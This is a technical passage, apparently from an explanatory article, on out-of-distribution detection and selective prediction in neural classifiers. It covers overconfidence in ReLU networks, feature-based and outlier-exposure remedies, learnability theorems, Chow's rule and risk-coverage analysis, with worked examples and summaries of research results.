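### Confident on unfamiliar inputs

Classifiers can also be confident on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell automobiles from trucks and then showed it dogs. It classified many of the dogs as trucks, with the same range of confidence as it had for real trucks.

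The last layer of a classifier shows how this can happen. It computes each logit from the feature vector $\phi(x)$ as $z_k = w_k^\top \phi(x) + b_k$, so the gap between the two logits is

$$z_{\text{truck}} - z_{\text{car}} = (w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{car}})^\top \phi(x) + b_{\text{truck}} - b_{\text{car}}$$

Only the component of $\phi(x)$ along the direction $w_{\text{truck}} - w_{\text{car}}$ affects the gap. Suppose this direction is (1, 0) and the constants cancel. A truck with features (4, 0) and a dog with features (4, 30) both have a gap of 4 and a confidence of 0.98, although their features are far apart. More directions matter when there are more classes, but even with a thousand classes, the softmax probabilities depend on at most 999 independent directions in a ResNet-50's 2,048-dimensional feature space.

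This error is common in practice. Li and colleagues tested 14 ImageNet classifiers on three OOD sets (ImageNet-OOD, textures and iNaturalist plants). At the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, MSP also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average, and the averages for maximum logit, entropy and energy were all above 60%. A random score would accept 95% of OOD images, so these scores contain some information about OOD status. But on photographs of striped textures, detection was close to chance.

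They found even worse results for text. They used BART, a language model trained on the Multi-NLI dataset to classify whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. Its accuracy was 96.3%. One OOD dataset, SNLI, consists of sentences from image captions, and another, QNLI, comes from questions about Wikipedia articles. On SNLI, the four scores accepted 95% to 96% of the inputs, no better than a random score. For QNLI, their results table shows 83% to 88%, although they write in the text that the figure is above 92%.

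Whether BART's confidence on SNLI is a fault depends on the purpose of the detector. SNLI has the same three labels as Multi-NLI, so the shift between them is a covariate shift, and a model that handles SNLI's captions well should be confident about them. Li and colleagues note that developers design networks to give stable predictions under such shifts. For example, convolutional networks respond similarly when an object moves across an image. Detecting covariate shift from predictions therefore works against that design.

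### Confidence that grows with distance

For some networks, confidence even approaches 100% as an input moves away from the training data. Many neural networks use the ReLU function, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves other numbers unchanged. A network built from ReLUs and linear layers is piecewise linear, meaning it divides the input space into finitely many convex regions, and within each region every logit is a linear function of the input plus a constant.

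Now start at the origin and move in a straight line. The line can cross each convex region only once, so it eventually enters a region that it never leaves. From then on, every logit changes at a constant rate, and so does the gap between any two logits. If the gap between two classes starts at 0 and grows by 0.5 per unit of distance, the confidence grows as follows:

| Distance | Logit gap | Confidence |
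|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 2 | 1 | 73.1% |
| 10 | 5 | 99.3% |
| 20 | 10 | 99.995% |

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that a ReLU network's confidence in some class approaches 1 as an input moves farther away in almost any direction. The proof requires that no two classes have identical linear coefficients in any region, because the gap between their scores would then stay constant. They consider this a very weak condition for a normally trained network.

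The other condition, that inputs can grow without limit, matters more. Pixel values have a fixed range, so the theorem doesn't directly apply to images. It also doesn't cover transformers, because attention and layer normalisation are not piecewise linear. The theorem therefore can't explain why a classifier labels an ordinary photograph of a dog as a truck, or why a language reward model is confident about gibberish. It applies best to data such as sensor readings, which can take values far outside their usual range.

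Temperature scaling only makes the effect appear farther out. With a temperature of 2, the network in the table reaches 99.3% confidence at distance 20 instead of 10. Energy may not help either. If the two logits always average zero, as they tend to under plain gradient descent, they are 2.5 and −2.5 at distance 10. The energy then falls from −0.7 at the origin to −2.5, which wrongly suggests a more familiar input.

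This behaviour comes from the architecture, and other classifiers can avoid it. In a radial basis function network, each logit is a weighted sum of bell-shaped bumps centred on the training inputs. A bump's height falls with the distance $r$ from its centre as $e^{-\gamma r^2}$, where $\gamma$ sets its width, so all the logits approach 0 far from the data. Suppose $\gamma$ is 1 and the absolute differences between two classes' weights add up to 100. At a distance of 3 from the nearest training input, the gap between the two logits is at most $100\,e^{-9}$, or about 0.012, and the two-class confidence is at most 50.3%. Hein and colleagues described finding a class of neural networks with a similar guarantee as a very important open problem.

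### Looking at the features instead

A distance in feature space, such as the Mahalanobis distance, can detect differences that don't affect the logits. The dog with features (4, 30) would be easy to detect this way. But the method works only if the network computes features that distinguish the OOD inputs, and it may not learn such features if they don't reduce the training loss.

Li and colleagues demonstrated this with a network that learned to classify airplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy. This task didn't require features that separate cats from dogs, and the network's features for dogs almost entirely overlapped with those for cats. The Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

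To estimate how much of the error was due to overlapping features, they trained a linear classifier to separate the features of ID and OOD images. They call it an oracle, because a real detector has no OOD examples to learn from. They treat the gap between its AUROC and 1 as irreducible error for any detector that uses the same features. That is a little too strong, because a linear classifier can draw only flat boundaries, and one with curved boundaries might do better. But the oracle's advantage over ordinary detectors shows that features often contain more information about whether an input is OOD than those detectors use.

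Much of the remaining error came from irrelevant features. Li and colleagues used both ID and OOD images to choose a few principal components, the directions in which the features vary most, and computed the Mahalanobis distance from these alone. This raised AUROC by over 10 percentage points on average. But the best directions depended on the OOD data, so an operator with only ID data can't tell which to keep. For a small vision transformer, the 32 components that worked well for ImageNet-OOD worsened detection of textures and iNaturalist plants.

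Combining features and logits also gave mixed results. Li and colleagues added a normalised Mahalanobis score to a normalised MSP score. The sum improved detection of textures for some models but had no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. ViM, a more elaborate combination of features and logits, did not consistently beat simpler methods. When ID and OOD inputs have the same features, they also have the same logits, so combining features and logits cannot separate the inputs.

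### Training on unfamiliar examples

If ID data alone don't teach a network to recognise unfamiliar inputs, an obvious response is to add examples of such inputs to its training. Outlier exposure does this by training the classifier to be uncertain about a collection of outliers. For an ID input $x$ with label $y$ and an outlier $x'$, the loss is

$$\ell = -\log p_y(x) \;-\; \frac{\alpha}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x')$$

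where $K$ is the number of classes and $\alpha$ sets the weight of the outlier term. That term is smallest when all classes have the same probability. With two classes and $\alpha = 1$, an outlier with probabilities of 0.5 and 0.5 contributes 0.69 to the loss, while one with 0.95 and 0.05 contributes 1.52.

Li and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier this way. It became better at detecting most of the image sets with new classes, but not handwritten digits, which look very different from the natural photographs used as outliers in training. On images that showed the ten known classes in an unfamiliar form, such as photographs from other collections or with added noise, blur or fog, its accuracy was over 10% lower than with standard training. The added term teaches the classifier to be uncertain about a wide range of unusual images, including some that show known classes such as cats and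 trucks.

Hein and colleagues used artificial noise instead of a collection of outliers. They made the noise by shuffling the pixels of training images or choosing pixel values at random, then smoothing the result. After training on this noise alone, the network was still highly confident on some inputs close to the noise images, so they searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence and trained the network to be uncertain about that variant. This lowered confidence on noise and on unrelated image datasets, with a similar error rate on the original task. Noise is a convenient stand-in for far-OOD inputs, but it has little in common with near-OOD inputs such as an unknown breed of animal.

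Another option is to give the classifier an extra class for everything else. This addresses the misspecification most directly, because the classifier can assign probability to "none of the known classes". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans, which resemble cups, into the extra class, but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which have more in common with porcupines. The extra class's training examples must therefore represent the unfamiliar inputs the classifier will later receive. Li and colleagues consider this unrealistic for a self-driving car, because the unfamiliar object is different each time.

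### More data and larger models

Li and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty as an OOD score, because it shrinks as the training data grow. They argue that with unlimited ID data, only one model would remain plausible, so there would be no epistemic uncertainty left to detect OOD inputs, although such inputs would still exist. They illustrated this with a Laplace approximation on the last layer of a network that classified airplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training data, OOD detection got worse and approached the performance of a single model.

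ID data may never determine the whole model, although the argument assumes that they eventually do. In a Laplace approximation, a feature that is always zero in the training data adds nothing to $H$, the matrix that measures how well the data determine the weights. The model's uncertainty on an input with this feature therefore stays high however many ID examples it is trained on. A flexible network may also have many weight settings that fit all possible ID data but give different predictions elsewhere. Epistemic uncertainty can therefore remain even with unlimited ID data, but only in directions that those data don't constrain, and nothing guarantees that an unfamiliar input differs from the training data in one of these directions.

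ReLU networks give another reason to be cautious about ensembles. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) trained an ensemble to estimate a quantity that falls with the square of the distance from a centre. At distances beyond the training data, the ensemble's average error was 2.42, while the disagreement between its members was only 9% as large. The true curve keeps flattening, but the networks shared an architectural limitation that made them all continue in straight lines in the same direction.

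Manchingal (2025) is more hopeful about epistemic uncertainty. *Epistemic Deep Learning* proposes networks that assign belief to sets of classes as well as single ones, so a network can assign belief to "cat or dog" without dividing it between the two. She reports better OOD detection than with traditional approaches. Her tests with CIFAR-10 include house numbers and landscape photographs as OOD data. Success on images so different from CIFAR-10 doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, who claim that the signals fail in identifiable cases but don't deny that they can do well on benchmarks.

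Larger models with broader training help more clearly. The table gives the share of OOD images that MSP accepted for some of the networks that Li and colleagues tested:

| Network | ImageNet-OOD | Textures |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 77.4% | 66.2% |
| ConvNeXt V2-L | 69.6% | 55.1% |
| ViT-G/14 DINOv2 | 56.2% | 48.0% |

DINOv2 learned its features from a very large collection of unlabeled images. Even so, MSP failed to detect more than half of the ImageNet-OOD images. The linear oracle had an error of over 5% on DINOv2's features, and the best ordinary detector did worse than the oracle.

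Among a wider set of 54 models, those with higher ImageNet accuracy were generally better at OOD detection. The relationship was less consistent above about 75% accuracy, where the pre-training data made a large difference. Some of the best detectors of ImageNet-OOD had, like EVA02-L, already trained on ImageNet-21k, the dataset ImageNet-OOD was drawn from. Their good detection is useful if the same things appear in deployment, but it is not evidence that they can detect things they have never seen.

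### The missing half of Bayes' rule

Why should the remedies depend so much on the choice of OOD data? The probability that an input $x$ is OOD depends on three quantities: the density $p(x)$ of ID inputs, the density $q(x)$ of OOD inputs, and the share $\pi$ of inputs in use that are OOD. By Bayes' rule,

$$P(\text{OOD} \mid x) = \frac{\pi\, q(x)}{\pi\, q(x) + (1-\pi)\, p(x)}$$

Training data from the ID distribution can reveal $p$, but they contain no information about $q$ or $\pi$.

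In Li and colleagues' toy case, ID numbers come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and OOD numbers from one with mean 2. Suppose half of all inputs are OOD. The numbers 2 and −2 are equally rare among ID inputs, but the probability of being OOD is 88% for 2 and only 0.2% for −2. If the OOD numbers had a mean of −2 instead, these probabilities would swap, even though the ID data would be the same. An operator therefore can't determine from the ID data alone which of the two numbers to flag.

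An operator could use a generative model to estimate the input density $p(x)$ and flag inputs where it is low, but even a perfect estimate need not give the best detector. In the toy case, the exact density falls equally on both sides of 0, so the detector ranks numbers by their distance from 0 and has an AUROC of 0.855. A normal distribution centred far to the left describes the ID data badly, but its density is lower for larger numbers, so it ranks them in the right order. Its AUROC approaches 0.921, the best possible in this case, as the centre moves further left.

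Li and colleagues found a similar conflict with real features. They fitted a Gaussian to each ImageNet class in the features of a ResNet-50, as the Mahalanobis method does, and then gradually replaced the fitted covariance matrix with the identity matrix. As they did so, the Gaussians described the ID data less well but detected ImageNet-OOD steadily better.

For a diffusion transformer (an image generator) trained on ImageNet, the loss detected iNaturalist plants reasonably well but failed badly on textures. The generator could often restore texture photographs accurately after noise was added, although it had never trained on them.

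Densities also depend on how the input is measured. Suppose $x$ is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so its density is 1 everywhere. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, the density becomes $1/(2\sqrt{y})$. The input $x = 0.1$ now has a density of 5 and $x = 0.9$ has a density of 0.56, so the second looks more unusual even though the inputs haven't changed. The ratio $q(x)/p(x)$ doesn't have this problem, because the change multiplies both densities by the same factor at each input.

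The level of detail a model captures also affects which inputs it treats as OOD. Li and colleagues imagine a dataset with 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If dogs and cats are equally common, and breeds are equally common within each species, a model that captures breed frequencies gives each dog breed a hundredth of the probability of each cat breed. A detector that flags low-probability inputs would then treat dogs as more OOD than cats, which is useless to someone who wants to find animals of other species.

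A detector trained only on ID data therefore relies on an assumption about $q$, the density of OOD inputs, even if nobody states it. Flagging inputs with low density under the ID data is the best policy if OOD inputs spread evenly over the input space, because $q$ is then constant. Flagging inputs with low confidence works well if OOD inputs tend to have few of the features that separate the known classes. These assumptions often hold for accidental shifts, but they can fail when someone deliberately builds an input to look familiar.

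### When can a detector learn from ID data alone?

Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) proved theorems about this difficulty in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*. In their setup, a learning algorithm is trained only on ID examples and may face any pair of ID and OOD distributions from a given set. OOD detection is learnable for that set if the algorithm's error approaches the lowest possible error for every pair as the number of ID examples grows.

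If the set contains all possible pairs, OOD detection is not learnable except in trivial cases, as the toy example shows. With OOD numbers centred on 2 and equal numbers of ID and OOD inputs, the best rule flags everything above 1 and misclassifies 16% of inputs. If the OOD numbers are centred on −2, that same rule misclassifies 58%, and the best rule flags everything below −1. The ID examples are the same in both cases, so an algorithm trained only on them can't determine which rule to use. It could instead flag numbers far from 0 in either direction, but the best such rule misclassifies about 22% of inputs in both cases, and more ID data would not reduce this to 16%.

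Here the ID and OOD distributions overlap. Fang and colleagues proved that learning can also be impossible without overlap, if the detector comes from a family of limited complexity that can accept infinitely many inputs as ID. They also found conditions under which learning is possible. For detectors based on fully connected networks, one such condition is that the number of possible inputs is finite. Digital images meet this condition, but a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values with 256 levels each, so the guarantee doesn't indicate how many examples a detector would need in practice.

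More encouragingly, Fang, Li and colleagues conclude that OOD detection is learnable for images when the OOD images clearly differ from ID images in both content and style. They advise designing different algorithms for different situations rather than expecting one to work everywhere. A longer version of the work, *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (2024), proves similar results for the area under the curve, which doesn't depend on a threshold. So the difficulty lies in ranking the inputs as well as in choosing a threshold.

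Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, wanted to explain why detectors work reasonably well in practice despite such pessimistic theory. They relaxed the definition of learnability so that the number of examples needed can depend on the particular distributions, with no single limit for all of them. Even then, a lack of overlap between the ID and OOD distributions doesn't guarantee that detection is learnable, because OOD inputs may lie arbitrarily close to ID inputs.

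Learning becomes possible if every OOD input is more than some known distance $\tau$ from every possible ID input. The detector can then accept any input within $\tau$ of a training example and flag the rest. It never accepts an OOD input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training examples fill in the ID region. If that region also has a limited size, one can say in advance how many examples are enough.

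This is a theoretical counterpart of the good results on far OOD. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may succeed because real data and benchmarks have such helpful properties. But the operator has to know $\tau$ and measure distance in a space where the separation exists. Photographs of cats and dogs are easy to tell apart, yet their features overlapped almost entirely in the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. The number of examples needed to fill a region also grows very quickly with the number of dimensions.

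### Far from the data but answerable

Even a detector that measured distance perfectly might flag inputs that don't need flagging. Rocha and colleagues also ran an experiment in which the training data settled the answers to some distant questions. The task was to learn the function

$$f(x,y) = \sin(x^2+y^2)$$

from 1,200 points between 1 and 2.2 units from the origin. They then asked for its value at points between 2.2 and 4 units away. A program that searched through possible formulas found the exact one from the training data.

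The sine function repeats every $2\pi$, or about 6.28, so some distant points have the same value as points in the training region. At a distance of 2.8 from the origin, $x^2+y^2$ is 7.84. Subtracting 6.28 gives 1.56, which is within the training data's range of 1 to 4.84. At a distance of 2.4, the same calculation gives 5.76 − 6.28 = −0.52, which is outside that range. By this test, the training data and the repeating pattern together determined the answers to 56.3% of the distant queries.

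Both standard warning signals were higher for the queries with determined answers, where they should have been lower. These queries were further from the nearest training point on average (1.16 units, compared with 0.82 for the other queries) and caused more disagreement in an ensemble of six networks (0.78 compared with 0.57). As detectors of queries whose answers were not determined, distance had an AUROC of about 0.31 and disagreement about 0.33, both worse than chance.

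An answer counts as determined only for someone who has found the repeating pattern, which the ensemble had not learned. Its average error was 4.43 on the determined queries and 4.21 on the others. Because it was about equally wrong on both, its greater disagreement on the determined queries did not misrepresent its reliability. The experiment used only one artificial function, but it shows that an input can be far from the data and still be answerable, and that a flag based on distance or disagreement can lead an operator to discard questions that a different model could answer from the same data.

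### What the critique leaves standing

Some poor results come from faulty tests. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) describes a near-OOD benchmark that mistakenly included one of the training classes in its OOD data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. Better test design can remove this kind of flaw, while Li and colleagues argue that some error remains even on clean benchmarks. The paper presents its finding as complementary to their argument.

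A proof that no detector handles every possible shift doesn't rule out one that works well on the shifts a particular system encounters. EVA02-L with its best score, for example, missed hardly any iNaturalist plants but many near-OOD images. Good results on one kind of unfamiliar input are weak evidence about another.

Li and colleagues are more positive about broad pre-training than about any other remedy. They accept that it generally improves detection and recommend it to anyone who uses a supervised classifier to detect out-of-distribution inputs. A network that has learned to distinguish many kinds of objects is more likely to have features that separate a new object from the known classes. The automobile-truck network didn't need to learn what a dog looks like to perform its task, but a network trained on thousands of classes has probably learned this.

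Much of the critique assumes that the operator wants to know which distribution an input came from, but operators often care more about whether the model's answer is wrong. Flagging a photograph of a cat and a dog is a mistake in OOD detection, but it may help someone who wants to check doubtful answers. Accepting a blurred image of a dog does no harm if the classifier labels it correctly. This defence of using uncertainty doesn't extend to the dogs that looked like trucks, because the classifier was confident and wrong about them.

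## How does OOD detection differ from selective prediction?

In selective prediction, a model abstains when its answer is too likely to be wrong, so the relevant measure is the error rate of the answers it gives, wherever the inputs come from. A selective classifier combines a classifier that proposes an answer with a selector that accepts or rejects it. The selector usually compares a score with a threshold, and many selectors use scores that OOD detectors also use, such as MSP. But a score that works well for one task can work badly for the other.

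### Chow's rule

How sure a classifier should be before it answers depends on the costs. Suppose a wrong answer costs 1, abstaining costs $d$, and a right answer costs nothing. If the top class has probability $m$, answering costs $1-m$ on average. Answering is cheaper than abstaining when $1-m < d$, or

$$m > 1-d$$

This is Chow's rule, named after C. K. Chow, who worked on character recognition in the 1950s. If asking a person is a fifth as bad as an error, then $d = 0.2$ and the classifier should answer when $m$ is above 0.8. With two classes, $m$ is never below 0.5, so a classifier should always answer if $d$ is above 0.5.

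The rule doesn't depend on why $m$ is low. The classifier should abstain on a photograph of a cat and a dog together, even though it is in-distribution. Noise and ignorance both lead to wrong answers, which is why Hofman and colleagues mostly used total uncertainty for selective prediction.

Chow's rule requires the true probability, but a classifier only provides an estimate. Suppose a classifier assigns a confidence of 0.9 to a set of answers, and only 70% of them are right. With $d = 0.2$, it would give all of these answers, with an average loss of 0.3 each, although the loss from abstaining would be 0.2. Better calibration fixes this kind of error.

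If a reward model gives two responses rewards of 2 and 1, its confidence that the first is better is 0.73, so with $d = 0.2$ it should abstain. It should also abstain when two responses to a familiar prompt are equally good, even though choosing the "wrong" one would do little harm, because every error carries the same penalty of 1.

### Risk and coverage

Operators often can't put a number on $d$, so they look at a range of thresholds. Coverage is the share of inputs the classifier answers, and selective risk is the error rate on those answers. Suppose a classifier ranks ten inputs by confidence and is wrong on the 6th, 9th and 10th:

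| Inputs answered | Coverage | Errors | Selective risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 100% | 3 | 30% |
| Top eight | 80% | 1 | 12.5% |
| Top five | 50% | 0 | 0% |

A risk-coverage curve plots risk against coverage. The area under it (AURC) is the average risk over all coverages, from the top input alone to all ten, and is 0.096 here. The best possible ranking would put the three errors last and have an AURC of 0.065, so the excess AURC is 0.031. A random ranking would have an AURC of 0.30 on average, which is an excess of 0.235. Dividing 0.031 by 0.235 gives a normalised AURC of 0.13, where 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 is a random one.

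If we add two OOD inputs on which the classifier is wrong and more confident than on any of the ten, the seven most confident answers contain two errors, a risk of 29%. No threshold gives a lower risk. A stricter threshold raises the risk because it rejects correct answers before the two confident errors. For example, answering only the top five inputs had no risk before and now has a risk of 40%.

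### Where the two aims part

Each input is either ID or OOD, and the classifier's answer is either right or wrong. The table shows what an ideal OOD detector and an ideal selector would do.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| ID | Both accept | The detector accepts, the selector rejects |
| OOD | The detector rejects, the selector accepts | Both reject |

OOD detection and selective prediction should both accept an ordinary dog that the classifier labels "dog" and reject an airplane that it labels "cat". They differ on an odd-looking dog from the training distribution that the classifier labels "cat". Selective prediction should reject it because the label is wrong, but OOD detection should accept it because the image is in-distribution. If blurred photographs count as OOD, the two also differ on a blurred dog that the classifier correctly labels "dog", which OOD detection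 should reject and selective prediction should accept.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 inputs are ID and the classifier gets 810 of them right. The other 100 have a covariate shift, and it gets 70 of those right. If it answers everything, its risk is 12%. A perfect OOD detector would reject all 100 shifted inputs, losing 70 right answers to remove 30 errors, and the risk would fall to 10%. A perfect selector would reject only the 120 errors, leaving 88% coverage and zero risk.

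With semantic shift, no answer on an OOD input can be right, so OOD detection helps more. If all 100 OOD inputs show unknown classes, the risk without a detector is 19%, and a perfect detector again lowers it to 10%. The remaining errors are all on ID inputs, which an OOD detector isn't meant to reject.

Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues (2023), in *Plugin estimators for selective classification with out-of-distribution detection*, cite a finding that standard OOD detectors tend to reject misclassified in-distribution (ID) inputs. An OOD benchmark counts each of these rejections as a false alarm, so it can underrate a detector's value to an operator who wants to avoid wrong answers.

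The difference matters more when a model can answer more OOD inputs correctly. Heng and Soh (2025), in *Know When to Abstain*, argue that most shifts vision-language models face in practice will be covariate shifts, because the list of classes is large and the user can change it to suit the task. If so, an OOD detector would often reject images that the model could label correctly.

### A rule for both

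An operator who wants to avoid both ID errors and OOD inputs can extend Chow's rule. Let $r$ be the probability that an input is OOD, and let $m$ now be the probability of the top class given that the input is ID. Suppose accepting an OOD input also costs 1. Answering is then free only if the input is ID and the label is right, which has probability $(1-r)m$. The expected cost of answering is $1-(1-r)m$, so the classifier should answer when

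$$(1-r)\,m > 1-d$$

With $m = 0.95$ and $d = 0.2$, an input with $r = 0.1$ has a product of 0.855, which is above 0.8, so the classifier answers. At $r = 0.3$ the product is 0.665 and it abstains. Confidence gives only $m$, so it is the same in both cases. Once $r$ reaches 0.2, the classifier should abstain even if $m$ is 1.

Accepting an OOD input may be worse than an ordinary error. If its loss is 5, the expected loss from answering is $(1-r)(1-m) + 5r$. With the same $m$ and $d$, the classifier should abstain once $r$ exceeds about 3%.

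Narasimhan and colleagues derived the best rule for general costs. In the case where both mistakes cost 1, one can rearrange the rule above into their form and reject when

$$(1-m) + (1-d)\,\frac{r}{1-r} > d$$

The first term is the doubt about the label. The second depends on $r/(1-r)$, which by Bayes' rule is proportional to the density of OOD inputs divided by the density of ID inputs. If the operator doesn't mind accepting OOD inputs, only the first term remains and the result is Chow's rule. If the operator cares only about OOD inputs, the rule is a threshold on this density ratio.

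They also prove that thresholding MSP alone can give arbitrarily bad decisions, even when the OOD inputs are simply a class missing from the training data. Suppose airplanes turn up in use, but the classifier has trained only on cats and dogs. The best it can do is divide the true probabilities of cat and dog by their sum:

| | True cat / dog / airplane | Classifier's cat / dog | $r$ | $(1-r)m$ |
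|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input A | 60% / 30% / 10% | 67% / 33% | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| Input B | 19% / 1% / 80% | 95% / 5% | 0.80 | 0.19 |

MSP scores input B higher, which is probably an airplane. Multiplying by $1-r$ undoes the division and recovers the true probability of "cat". The maximum logit doesn't solve the problem, since it also contains no information about the distribution of OOD inputs.

### Estimating the missing part

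Narasimhan and colleagues tried two ways to estimate $r$, which ID data alone can't determine. In the first, they took a weighted sum of MSP and an existing OOD score computed only from ID data, with weights that depend on the costs. This gives the best rule only if the OOD score is a good estimate of the density ratio.

Their second approach uses an unlabelled sample from deployment, which mixes ID and OOD inputs. They train an extra output to tell this sample from the ID training data, and from it estimate the ratio of the two densities. Write $p$, $q$ and $p_{\text{mix}}$ for the densities of ID inputs, OOD inputs and the mixed sample, and $s$ for the share of ID inputs in the mixed sample. Then

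$$\frac{p_{\text{mix}}(x)}{p(x)} = s + (1-s)\,\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}$$

On inputs that could only be ID, $q$ is zero and the ratio equals $s$. The operator can therefore estimate $s$ from a few such inputs and then solve for $q/p$ for other inputs. If $s$ is 0.4 and a new input has a ratio of 3.4, that input is five times as probable under the OOD distribution as under the ID distribution.

Both approaches were tested with a CIFAR-100 classifier on test sets that were half ID and half OOD. Accepting an OOD image counted three times as much as an ID error. The table gives areas under the resulting risk-coverage curves, so lower is better. The mixed sample contained random web images, which differed from the OOD images in the tests.

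| Score | House numbers | Scenes | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.318 | 0.337 | 0.350 |
| Energy | 0.285 | 0.320 | 0.328 |
| MSP plus size of the feature vector | 0.223 | 0.286 | 0.241 |
| MSP plus a residual score | 0.204 | 0.308 | 0.461 |
| Trained with the mixed sample | 0.289 | 0.305 | 0.249 |

The residual score measures the part of an input's features that lies outside the main directions of the training features. It helped most on house numbers but made results on textures much worse than with MSP alone. In another experiment, only 10% of the mixed sample was OOD, but those images came from the same source as the test. Training with this sample gave 0.218 on textures, compared with 0.318 for the better of the two simple combinations.

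The results also changed with the classifier. On ImageNet, the combination with the size of the feature vector was worse than MSP on all eight OOD test sets, and the combination with the residual score was better on five and worse on three. The form of the joint rule is therefore less of a problem than the estimate of $r$ it uses.

### Comparing right and wrong answers

The joint rule treats every accepted OOD input as an error, which is too harsh on a blurred dog that the classifier labels correctly. Let $a$ be the probability that the answer is right if the input is OOD. If only wrong answers cost anything, the classifier should answer when

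$$(1-r)\,m + r\,a > 1-d$$

With $m = 0.95$, $d = 0.2$ and $r = 0.3$, the earlier rule rejected the input. If $a$ is 0.9, the left side is 0.935 and the classifier should answer. The left side is the overall probability that the answer is right, so the new rule is Chow's rule again, applied to all the inputs the classifier receives in use.

Heng and Soh build their method on this pooled view. They divide inputs into those the classifier gets right, with density $p_c(x)$, and those it gets wrong, with density $p_w(x)$, and include both ID and shifted inputs in each group. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a classical result on choosing between two hypotheses, then gives the best score:

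$$s(x) = \frac{p_c(x)}{p_w(x)}$$

Among all selectors that reject a given share of the right answers, one that thresholds this ratio accepts the fewest wrong answers. The best score for OOD detection is instead $p(x)/q(x)$, the density of ID inputs divided by that of OOD inputs.

The ratio ranks inputs in the same order as the probability of being right. If $A$ is the classifier's overall accuracy, Bayes' rule gives

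$$P(\text{right} \mid x) = \frac{A\,p_c(x)}{A\,p_c(x) + (1-A)\,p_w(x)}$$

which rises whenever $p_c/p_w$ rises. MSP is therefore an optimal score if it equals this probability for every input. That is a much stronger condition than a low ECE, which only compares averages over many inputs. It is also more than a selector needs, because an overconfident classifier that ranks inputs in the right order would select the same ones at any given coverage.

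Their tests include two other scores. One is the gap between the top two logits, and temperature scaling can't change how this gap ranks inputs. For the other, they split labelled training examples by whether the classifier gets them right, then measure how close a new input's features are to examples in each group. If its nearest neighbours are 1 unit away among the right ones and 2 units away among the wrong ones, the score is $\log(2/1)$, or 0.69. If the distances are swapped, the score is −0.69.

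The table gives normalised AURCs for two image classifiers, CLIP and EVA, and for a text classifier that rates Amazon reviews. The image results are averages over ImageNet and mixtures of ImageNet with shifted versions of it, such as sketches and corrupted photographs.

| Score | CLIP | EVA | Reviews, shifted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 1.15 | 0.573 | 0.428 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.569 | 0.284 | 0.750 |
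| MSP | 0.387 | 0.264 | 0.401 |
| Gap between top two logits | 0.200 | 0.172 | 0.410 |
| Distance to right and wrong examples | 0.225 | 0.188 | 0.412 |
| Logit gap plus distance to right and wrong examples | 0.163 | 0.166 | 0.394 |

Energy often beats MSP at OOD detection, but it did worse than MSP at selective prediction in all three cases, and with CLIP it was worse than a random ranking. This is probably partly because a photo of a cat and a dog can have low energy even though either label is about equally likely to be the correct one.

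The combined score did better than MSP in all three cases, though only slightly on reviews. A version that used Mahalanobis distances to right and wrong examples was the best for EVA, at 0.157. Another version, which added these distances to MSP, was the best for reviews, at 0.387. The combined score needs labelled examples, but not many. For CLIP, it matched the logit gap alone with 0.1% of the labelled ImageNet data and did better with 1%.

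The densities in the theory cover shifted inputs, but Heng and Soh estimate the distances from ordinary training examples. Their score can flag a shifted input that resembles an earlier mistake. However, the training examples don't include mistakes that occur only under the shift, so good results on these test sets don't guarantee good results on others.

### The gap to a perfect ranking

Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, measure how far a selector falls short of a perfect one, which ranks every right answer ahead of every wrong one. If the classifier's overall accuracy is $A$, a perfect selector has accuracy 1 at coverage $c \le A$ and $A/c$ at higher coverage. The selective-classification gap is this ideal accuracy minus the actual accuracy at the same coverage.

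In the example with ten inputs, the overall accuracy is 70%, so a perfect ranking would give 100% accuracy at 60% coverage. The actual accuracy there is five out of six, or 83%, so the gap is 17 points. At 80% coverage both accuracies are 87.5%, so the gap is zero. Averaging the gap over all coverages gives the excess AURC.

Their upper bound on the gap has terms for noisy labels, a classifier that is too simple, a poor ranking, a small test set, and a remainder for imperfect training and distribution shift. Only the noise term can't be reduced. The ranking term compares the inputs the selector accepts with the best ones it could have accepted. Suppose four inputs have true probabilities of 0.95, 0.9, 0.6 and 0.5 of being answered correctly. The best choice at 50% coverage is the first two, which average 0.925. A selector that picks the first and third averages 0.775, so its ranking error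 is 0.15.

Calibration may do little for selective prediction, because a transformation can make an overconfident classifier calibrated without changing the order of its confidences. The selector then still accepts the same inputs at any given coverage. Temperature scaling usually changes the order only a little. When Rabanser and Papernot tested it on three networks trained on CIFAR-100, it consistently lowered ECE but left the gap largely unchanged.

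An ensemble of five separately trained networks reduced the gap the most, because averaging their predictions changed the ranking. To check whether the ranking can improve, the paper suggests training a second model to predict the classifier's errors. If this model predicts them better than the classifier's own confidence does, the confidence is missing information that would help the selector.

Some calibration methods can make the selector worse. Histogram binning replaces all confidences within a range with one value, so the selector has to choose at random among inputs that the original confidence could rank. Temperature scaling doesn't improve the ranking, but it is useful for Chow's rule, which compares an estimated probability with $1-d$, because a calibrated confidence makes it easier to choose the right threshold on familiar data.

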